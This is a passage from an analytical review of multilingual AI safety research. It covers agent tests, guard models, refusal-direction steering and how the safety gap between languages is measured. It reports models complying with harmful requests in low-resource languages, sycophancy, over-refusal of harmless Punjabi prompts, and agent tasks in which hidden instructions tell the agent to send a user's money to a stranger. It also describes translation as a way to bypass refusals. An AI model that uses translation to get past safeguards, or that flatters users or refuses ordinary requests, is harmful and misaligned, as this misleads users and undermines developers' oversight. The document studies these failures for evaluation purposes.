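The second exercise also tested a dangerous capability in languages other than English, which none of the multilingual safety benchmarks described earlier do. Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity tests to find out whether Mistral Large's hacking ability changed with the language of the prompt. The UK institute ran each of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench ten times in English and ten times in Korean, 800 runs in total. Japan used Cybench data to compare Japanese with English.

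The network's summary gives no scores for this comparison. Those scores would show whether a user needs English to use the model's hacking skill. If the model hacks as well in Korean as in English but refuses less often in Korean, its developer has a bigger problem than either result alone would suggest.

### The third joint exercise

In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the second part, the institutes dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi, for a total of nine languages with 156 tasks in each. Most of the tasks came from existing English benchmarks, but Kenya contributed ten new ones about fraud,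 including phishing and impersonation.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that the agent could easily handle badly. In one, the user asked the agent to post a list of tweets, not having noticed that one of them contained a password.

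The institutes tested two models as agents. The larger one passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. When the two models' results were combined, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the larger model did better in English. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern between languages across types of risk and task.

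The test could easily have missed a moderate gap between languages. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, chance alone can move a language's score by about eight points in either direction. The institutes also ran each model only once in each language.

An agent can have a low pass rate without being unsafe. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by all tasks, including those that annotators couldn't assess because of a technical failure. In tasks that an agent could easily handle badly, failing to use a tool properly also counted as a fail. Execution failures were common in harmless tasks, at about 30% in English.

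Translation probably added to these failures in other languages. The institutes had to translate the tasks and parts of 132 simulated tools. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working, which could lower that language's safety score.

A confused answer could count as acceptable in the second exercise and raise a language's score, whereas a confused agent usually lowered the score in the third. The fall in scores between the two exercises is therefore hard to interpret. Seah and colleagues suggest that it may reflect greater safety problems with agents, but they acknowledge that the models, topics and amount of data also changed.

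### Judging agents

Two LLM judges scored the agents, and both disagreed with human annotators more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, the first disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the second on 23% to 41%. The second judge's developer claims support only for English. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

Both judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as harmless. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, annotators failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

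Agents are harder to judge because a judge has to follow a whole series of actions, but this may not explain the entire increase. After the second exercise, the institutes moved the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. Annotators who are less aware of a judge's verdict have less reason to agree with it, so the earlier disagreement rates may have been too low.

Replying in the wrong language was a smaller problem, but it varied by model and language. One model replied in the language of the task at least 99% of the time in every language. The other did so at most 98% of the time, and only about 50% of the time in Telugu.

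### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In November and December 2024, Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region. According to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*, over 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

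Participants in a challenge like this can draw on stereotypes from their own countries, but some are more skilled at attacking models than others. A higher success rate in one language could therefore mean that the model is more biased in that language or that the people testing it were more skilled. The challenge also tested only for bias, so it doesn't show whether the four models would refuse a dangerous request in the same languages.

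## Are models less safe in languages that receive less research?

Many models are less safe in languages that receive less research, but most of the evidence comes from small or old models. In leading closed models, the safety gap has mostly disappeared for the few low-resource languages that researchers have tested. Nobody has shown that a lack of research causes the gap where it remains.

The concern dates to 2023, when GPT-4's refusals often failed in low-resource languages, according to Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). Mustafa and Wu report that in MultiJail's tests that year, models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They also report that safety scores on the benchmark S-Eval were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. Developers have since replaced the models in these early tests.

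### Twelve South Asian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten models the 500 IndicSafe prompts in each of 12 languages and had GPT-4o label the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. When a model answered the same prompt in all 12 languages, its 12 responses all received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

Requiring the labels to match in all 12 languages overstates the inconsistency, because one different label breaks the match. If each language independently received the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. Some mismatches also reflect overlapping labels rather than differences in safety. The judge's instructions put an appropriate refusal under "safe" and a clear refusal under "refusal". In the published Kannada examples, an answer condemning arson is labeled safe and one declining to teach shoplifting is labeled a refusal,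 although neither helps the user do anything wrong.

Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, lower the figure further. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that it had labeled safe responses unsafe, or unsafe ones safe, in 48 of 400 sampled responses (12%). If such errors occurred at random, even a model that behaved identically in every language would get 12 matching labels only about 22% of the time.

The differences between models are easier to interpret. The share of responses judged unsafe was 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini, 45.5% for Mistral 7B and 49.5% for Qwen1.5 7B. The last two are small models from early 2024 or before. The judge counted factual errors as unsafe too, which penalises models with a poor command of these languages. Mistral 7B was also over-cautious, refusing 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

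Responses in Hindi and Marathi were safe more often, while prompts in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi got more refusals and ambiguous answers. Part of this difference may be due to Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's limit of 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer. Many models need more tokens to write a sentence in Odia than in Hindi, so the limit would cut off more Odia answers, and the labelling guidelines class incomplete answers as ambiguous. All 60,000 responses are to prompts in South Asian languages, so these rates don't measure a safety gap with English.

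### A re-test of Llama 3.1

Gaikwad compared other languages with English in a September 2026 test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The test took about two hours on a laptop. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 requests from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and used a small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, to label the answers.

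Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests about copyright. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so those requests measured its skill in each language more than its safety. On the remaining 75 requests, it gave no unsafe responses in English. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe: eight each in Swahili and Bengali, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and five in Tagalog.

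Chance is an unlikely explanation. If language made no difference, each unsafe response would have had a one-in-six chance of being in English, and the probability that none of the 35 were in English would be at most (5/6)³⁵, or about 0.2%.

Errors by the guard model are a more serious worry. The results would look the same if it wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers in the other languages but none in English. Gaikwad notes that no Yoruba speaker checked the six responses behind the highest Yoruba rate, and calls the experiment an existence proof. The experiment supports the claim that the tested model has a safety gap, but not any ranking of the five languages.

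### Agreeing with the user

Models can also become more sycophantic in other languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (June 2026), Shah, Singh and colleagues tested six open models in 38 languages, with 150 prompts on each of 33 topics. The models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token. The models didn't write any replies themselves. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing reply had the higher probability. "Zero-shot" here describes languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from developers' post-training data.

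| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model did worst in the zero-shot languages. The increase was about as large on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities, as on neutral ones, such as entertainment. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones. Gemma and Sarvam-M, whose developers put particular effort into Indian languages, showed almost no difference between the first two groups. The low-resource group includes Hindi, which Joshi and colleagues place in the second-highest of their six classes.

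These rates may partly reflect poor language comprehension. A model choosing at random would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, so Mistral's rise from 28% to 57% could mean that it could no longer distinguish the replies by meaning. Random choice can't easily explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but the wording of the agreeing reply may have been easier to predict.

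Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They argue that when a tokenizer breaks words into many fragments, the model represents meaning less well and its safety training fails to take effect. They call their evidence causal, but Gemma and Sarvam-M had more suitable training data for Indian languages as well as better tokenizers, and the study can't separate the two effects. They also measure fragmentation as tokens per word, using spaces to separate words. Khmer, Lao and Burmese aren't normally written with a space between every word, so this measure exaggerates fragmentation in the languages that matter most to the argument.

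### Guard models in Singapore

A guard model can fail in a language even when the chatbot behind it does not. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 guards on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, a creole based on English, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags:

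F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.89% | 68.82% | 39.04% | 2.32% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50% | 0.59% | 18.49% | 0.57% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.53% | 54.20% | 65.92% | 73.77% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.73% | 86.64% | 81.57% | 76.67% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.04% | 82.47% | 84.28% | 83.26% |

WildGuard caught only about 1% of the unsafe Tamil texts, so a company that relied on it in Tamil would have almost no filter. Its developers built it around English data. The failure is avoidable, since Qwen3Guard scored higher in Tamil than in Singlish. Performance also doesn't closely follow research attention. AWS's guard was almost as useless in Chinese, the second most studied language in safety research, as in Tamil.

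High scores also need some caution. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than any score in the table. F1 on this dataset can show that a guard misses unsafe text, but it is a poor measure of over-refusal.

### Larger and newer models

Alongside their Korean tests, Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The gap for low-resource languages had largely closed, and for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google it was within 1% in either direction. This is the best evidence on leading models, but the only low-resource languages in MultiJail are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Its prompts have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them.

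In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) compared 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring a refusal as 1 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 only because filters on their APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their scores show that the filters worked on these prompts in all four languages, but do not show how either model would have answered.

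For the other 12 models, the combined score for all four languages was on average 0.03 lower than the English score. English makes up a quarter of the combined score, so the drop in the other three languages was about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher with the other languages included.

The gap between closed and open models also appears in models that take spoken input. *RedVox* (2026) found that these models gave unsafe responses 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in other languages. Open models accounted for most of the difference. One of them, Voxtral, gave unsafe responses 28% of the time in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points above its English rate, while no closed model's overall rate exceeded 3.1%. For the safest model, GPT-realtime-2, 9.9% of responses were safe only because it misunderstood the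 input.

These tests provide little evidence about how leading models behave in languages such as Twi or Bashkir. Anthropic's own tests of harmful requests cover seven well-resourced languages, so they don't provide that evidence either.

### Does English safety training reach other languages?

The usual explanation for the safety gap is that safety training in English doesn't reach the model's internal representations of other languages. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful prompts, then subtract the average for harmless prompts. The result is called the refusal direction. In English, strengthening this direction makes a model refuse more, and weakening it makes the model refuse less.

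*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) presents evidence that languages share the same refusal signal. The researchers extracted the signal from English and changed its strength while models answered in 13 other languages, then repeated the test with signals from German, Chinese and Thai. Refusals changed in almost every language, whichever language the signal came from. But "safety-aligned" languages are those in which the model already refuses most harmful requests, so the finding is weaker evidence about languages in which refusals fail.

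*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English signal cut the failure rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Signals extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language.

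The partial success in Bashkir and Tajik suggests that the model can refuse in these languages but rarely detects that a prompt is harmful. Ivanova also found that the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped much more in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba than in English.

However, Ivanova used WildGuard, the guard that failed on Tamil, to decide whether the model had refused. If WildGuard was given the answers in Bashkir and Tajik, it may have missed many refusals. Incoherent answers also count as failures to refuse. The true rates of harmful answers could therefore be much lower than 87.9% and 92.0%.

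### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to suit local culture. For each language, the researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, r_L, and compared it with the English refusal direction, r_E:

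retained signal = 100 × (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the other language shift the model's representation as far along the refusal direction as English ones do. Zero means no shift in that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way. The table shows results for literal translations of the prompts, measured at one middle layer of each model.

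| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%. The exception is Llama's value for Swahili, which fits the native speakers' impression that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other African languages. Rewriting the prompts for local culture changed the values by only a few points, so unfamiliar references can't be the main problem.

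Oppong and colleagues argue that models understand these prompts but don't connect them to what they learned about refusing. They cite Mistral complying with a harmful request in coherent Swahili. In other cases the models plainly didn't understand. Qwen2.5 produced corrupted Amharic script, and AfriqueQwen, a fourth model the native speakers examined, inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. A weak refusal signal may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the language rather than a failure specific to safety.

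The signal also predicts behaviour poorly. The researchers estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase. Averaged across models, the probability was 3.6% in Hausa, where the retained signal is close to zero, but only 0.2% in Swahili, which includes the strongest signal in the table. If the retained signal controlled behaviour, Swahili should have had the higher probability. These figures understate refusals, because models can also refuse using different wording. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that all the models they tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

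### Changing the training

Training experiments provide better evidence about causes, because researchers change one thing and measure the effect. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) gave two small models extra safety training on 2,000 English examples. The table shows the models' unsafe-response rates on MultiJail before and after this training, as judged by the model Gemma 3.

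| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 0.6% | 21.9% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 37.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 33.4% | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 51.2% |

Whether English safety training carries over to other languages depends on the model as well as the language. It made Llama safer in every language. It also made Qwen safer in English and Korean, but hardly changed Qwen's safety in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. Qwen's safety gap between Swahili and English grew from 51 to 74 points, almost entirely because English improved.

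Shin and Hwang also trained Llama on ordinary Korean instructions with no safety examples. Its unsafe-response rate in Korean rose from 37.8% to 57.9%. This fits Deng and colleagues' argument that a model's ability in a language can outgrow its safety training, but further training on ordinary examples might weaken refusals in any language.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tried safety training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali on the same Qwen model. With standard fine-tuning, the unsafe-response rate in Bengali fell from 22.2% to 8.9%. Among languages not in the training data, the rate fell from 13.3% to 5.7% in Korean, rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese, and stayed at about 95% in Swahili.

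The direction of these changes is more reliable than the rates. In Qin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o judged 95% of the Qwen model's Swahili answers unsafe before any extra training. In Shin and Hwang's test, Gemma judged 73% unsafe, while Qwen3Guard judged 27% of the same answers unsafe.

### Research attention as a cause

None of these studies measures how much research a language receives. Most compare languages by the amount of data available, which tends to rise with research attention, tokenizer quality and the number of customers a developer hopes to serve. A correlation between safety and any one of these could be caused by the others. Safety failures can also affect research attention, since researchers may choose to study a language because models fail in it.

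The few direct comparisons don't show a clear relationship between research attention and safety. Yong and colleagues' chart of languages in safety papers includes Swahili but not Yoruba, yet Gaikwad found almost the same number of unsafe responses in both, eight and seven out of 75. Bengali, Javanese and Swahili are all low-resource by Deng and colleagues' definition, but when Qin and colleagues tested the original Qwen model, its unsafe-response rate in Swahili was more than four times its rate in either of the other two.

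In the training experiments, safety examples in Bengali made a model safer in Bengali, although English examples had barely helped. The experiments don't show how often published research leads developers to add such examples.

Results on MultiJail suggest that the safety gap can shrink without a matching change in the research gap. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of safety papers that covered a language other than English showed no clear trend, yet by 2026 leading models had almost no gap on MultiJail's low-resource languages. The number of such papers did grow, however. MultiJail is also widely used and may have prompted developers to act, so it may have improved safety in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese more than their share of the literature would suggest.

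## Why do studies disagree about the size of the safety gap?

Studies disagree about the size of the safety gap because they use different prompts, summarize results differently and make different scoring errors. These differences can change the result even when the model and languages are the same. Three studies from 2026 tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in English and Bengali, and their results imply gaps of 11, 17 and 33 percentage points.

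Gaikwad counted unsafe answers to requests from HarmBench, and Shin and Hwang did the same with MultiJail. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, and reported how many harmful prompts the model refused. The table counts the rest of the harmful prompts as failures.

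| Study | Harmful prompts | Failures in English | Failures in Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad | 75 | 0% | 10.7% | 10.7 points |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation* | 200 | 2.5% | 19.4% | 16.9 points |
| Shin and Hwang | 315 | 10.2% | 42.8% | 32.6 points |

### Averages and worst cases

The size of the gap depends on whether researchers compare English with the average across languages or with the worst-scoring language. The table shows both comparisons for three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested on XSafety in 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. Yong and colleagues reworked the scores to get the averages and worst cases. Higher scores are safer.

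| Model | English | Average | Worst language | English minus average | English minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.56 | 62.6 | 13.4 | 36.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.17 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 | 24.7 | 75.6 |

Vicuna's gap is about 25 points by the average and 76 by the worst case.

Using a model's score in its worst language as a measure has drawbacks. Comparing models this way can mean comparing different languages, since Bengali was the worst language for ChatGPT and Vicuna but not for PaLM-2. The worst score also tends to fall as researchers add languages, because each addition can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A study of 79 languages will therefore usually report a lower worst score than a study of ten, even for the same model. With few prompts per language, the worst score may also be partly due to chance.

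The fourth model, Llama-2, has no score in Arabic or Bengali, so Yong and colleagues' average and worst case for it cover only the other languages. The missing scores probably make Llama-2 look better than it is, because two of the other three models did very badly in Bengali. For example, if a model averaged 90 in eight languages and would have scored 20 in each of the other two, its true average would be 76 and its true worst case 20.

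Neither measure shows how often an attacker could get an unsafe answer by trying the same prompt in several languages. Researchers would need to report the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer in at least one language. If a model gave unsafe answers to 5% of prompts in each of ten languages, and the failures were independent, that share would be about 40%.

### An item response model

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of unsafe responses that a single unsafe-response rate combines. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

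One study tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at several randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

The model has four main parameters:

- θ (theta) is how safe a configuration is in general.
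- β (beta) is how hard a prompt is to answer safely, estimated from English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder a language makes all prompts.
- τ (tau) is how much harder a particular prompt is in a particular language, beyond what β and γ predict.

There are also two adjustments. δ (delta) allows a configuration to be unusually safe or unsafe in one language, and α (alpha) is how sharply a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. For configuration j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe response is:

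P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In English, γ, τ and δ are zero. Zhang and colleagues call τ the "cross-lingual safety gap", but τ concerns a single prompt. The difference between a model's overall rates in two languages also depends on γ and δ.

This example uses averages from the study for θ (1.30), α (2.72) and δ in Bengali (−0.26), and invented values for β (0) and γ (0.30). The table compares English with two Bengali cases, one where the prompt has no extra difficulty and one where τ is 0.46, the median size in the study.

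| Case | Ability minus difficulty | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.30 − 0 = 1.30 | 2.8% |
| Bengali, τ = 0 | 1.04 − 0.30 = 0.74 | 11.8% |
| Bengali, τ = 0.46 | 1.04 − 0.76 = 0.28 | 31.8% |

Moving from English to the last row lowers the model's margin by 1.02 and raises its unsafe-response rate by 29 percentage points. If θ were 3 instead of 1.30, the same move would raise the rate only from 0.03% to 0.46%, a gap of less than half a percentage point even though the rate would be 16 times as high.

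A small gap in percentage points can mean that the prompts are too easy for the model. This may partly explain why leading models show almost no gap on MultiJail, whose prompts date from 2023. Harder prompts might reveal a gap in these models.

### Models that are less safe in English

In Zhang and colleagues' results, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, and English was the least safe of all ten languages for those 22. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Several configurations are the same model at different settings, so the 22 results are not independent. Counting each model once gives nearly the same proportion, six of 16.

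Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was much larger without step-by-step reasoning (35.4% and 18.8%) than with it (10.0% and 6.8%).

One possible explanation is that Grok didn't understand the Bengali prompts. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a language model flag responses that showed incomprehension, such as requests to translate the question. It flagged about 4% of Grok's Javanese responses and fewer than 2% of its Swahili and Bengali ones. Removing these changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that did worst in English and found that the models complied in detail in English but refused briefly in the low-resource language.

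They repeated the test on part of XSafety with 53 configurations and again found 22 that were least safe in English. They take this as evidence that the reversal isn't specific to MultiJail. However, the second group of 22 has eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones than the first. Whether a model does worst in English therefore seems to depend partly on the prompts, although chance had more influence on the XSafety results because that test used only one response per prompt.

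The split between γ and τ is less certain than the raw rates. If every prompt were equally harder in Swahili, a large γ would fit the data as well as a large τ for every prompt. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for those prompts. In their test on simulated data where half of the prompts were harder in other languages by the same amount, 60% of the anchors the method chose were affected prompts, worse than choosing at random. With a mixture of harder and easier prompts like the one in their own estimates, the figure was 27%. A fault that makes many translated prompts harder could therefore be mistaken for a property of the language.

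When Zhang and colleagues ranked configurations by θ instead of by overall unsafe-response rate, 43% moved at least ten places. Their statistical model predicted responses well in a held-out language, but for a held-out model family it did slightly worse than a prediction based only on how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language.

### Different prompts, different gaps

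Whether a model is safer in English than in other languages can depend on the prompts used to test it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on prompts made from HarmBench in 60 languages and from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, in 44 languages. The same LLM judge scored all the answers. The table compares unsafe-response rates on the original English prompts with average rates on the translated ones.

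| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Gemma's gap changes sign, but its 6.5% rate on HarmBench is only 13 of 200 prompts, so the difference there could be chance. Llama's higher rate in English on HarmBench is harder to attribute to chance, because it is 13%, or 26 prompts, and the average translated rate is less than half that.

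The translated prompts also differ from the originals in more than language. To avoid refusals by the translating model, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful words in each prompt with placeholders, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with new harmful terms. Some of these terms may be easier to recognise as dangerous than the words they replaced.

Two studies that use HarmBench may still test different things, because it includes both "standard" requests, which stand alone, and "contextual" requests, which come with background material. Neuwinger and colleagues dropped the contextual requests, but Gaikwad kept them. Across the five languages other than English in Gaikwad's study, the model answered 19.2% of contextual requests unsafely (24 of 125), compared with 4.4% of standard ones (11 of 250). Without the contextual requests, the overall gap in that study would have been less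 than half as large.

### Counting only prompts answered safely in English

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tests ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its bypass rate excludes prompts that a model already answers unsafely in English, and measures the share of the remaining prompts that get an unsafe answer after translation. Mean bypass rates range from 21.9% to 44.4%.

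This measure suits one kind of attack, in which someone translates a request that failed in English. It is less suited to comparing how safe a model is for speakers of two languages, because it ignores prompts that get safer responses in translation. The two invented models below have the same bypass rate on 100 prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 40 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in translation | 27 of 90 | 18 of 60 |
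| Unsafe in both | 8 | 22 |
| Unsafe in translation, total | 35 | 40 |
| Bypass rate | 30% | 30% |
| Safety gap | 25 points | 0 points |

A bypass rate can never be negative, so it cannot show that a model is less safe in English. Grok would have a positive bypass rate in Bengali if even one prompt that it refused in English worked in Bengali. The findings of Migone and of Zhang and colleagues could therefore both be right about the same model, even though they appear to contradict each other.

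Randomness can also produce a bypass rate when a model is equally safe in every language. Suppose a model answers every harmful prompt unsafely 10% of the time, in every language. If researchers run each prompt once and keep those with safe English answers, 10% of the kept prompts will still get unsafe answers in translation. Running the English prompts again would show how much of the bypass rate comes from this effect. The effect matters more for models whose answers vary from run to run, and Zhang and colleagues found more of this variation in low-resource languages.

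Conditioning on English safety also makes models hard to compare. Migone applied three versions of the condition to the same responses. All three were meant to estimate the same quantity, but nine of the ten models changed rank between versions.

Studies that count only the prompts a model refused in English can disagree because different models refuse different prompts. Suppose Model A refuses only the 40 most blatant of 100 harmful requests in English, and ten of those 40 succeed in Yoruba, for a bypass rate of 25%. Model B refuses the same 40 and another 50 that are more subtle. In Yoruba, six of the blatant requests and 25 of the subtle ones succeed, for a bypass rate of 34%. Model B looks worse because its rate includes harder prompts. On the 40 requests that both models refused in English, its rate is only 15%.

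### The company behind the 79-language study

The study comes from Welo Data, which sells multilingual data for training AI and is part of the translation company Welocalize. A press release, MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, describes an earlier version with the same number of models and languages. Welo Data (2026) named Migone as the presenter of the research at a conference in Qatar.

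The company sells tests, so it benefits if customers believe the gap is large. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the finding that the rankings are unstable doesn't help it sell tests. But the company's other descriptions of the research need to be read with care.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports that unsafe-response rates rose by up to 25 percentage points in low-resource languages. It also reports a four- to fivefold rise "in some cases", referring to hate and self-harm, the categories in which models did best in English. The press release gives rates for hate and discrimination of below 10% in English and 40–50% in several low-resource languages.

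On its leaderboard page, however, Welo Data reports a result of "4-5x higher" for low-resource languages across the tested models. This can't be true of every model. The company describes one group of models whose unsafe-response rates were consistently high in all languages and rose by less than six points. A rate that quadruples with so small a rise must start below 2%.

The leaderboard covers nine models in 51 languages. Welo Data chose its 50 prompts to maximize the difference between English and low-resource languages, and prioritized low-resource languages where earlier tests had found large gaps. Such a test may be useful for comparing models under difficult conditions, but it will exaggerate the gap for ordinary harmful prompts. The company's statement that every model became less safe outside English is also much less informative than it would be for a random selection.

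The English baseline is also imprecise. Each model gives 50 responses in English and 1,750 in low-resource languages. If a model's English rate is 10%, the margin of error is about eight points. The margin for the low-resource rate is about 1.4 points if the responses are treated as independent, but they are all answers to the same 50 prompts.

### Judges that are weaker in some languages

A judge can make the gap look smaller or larger, depending on the kind of error it makes. If r is the true unsafe-response rate, c is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then:

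measured rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the true rates of unsafe answers are 10% in English and 20% in Bengali. In English, the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, giving a measured rate of 11.3%. If it catches only 70% of unsafe answers in Bengali and still wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the measured Bengali rate is 15.6% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 4. If it catches 95% but wrongly flags 10% of safe answers, the measured Bengali rate is 27% and the gap grows to about 16 points.

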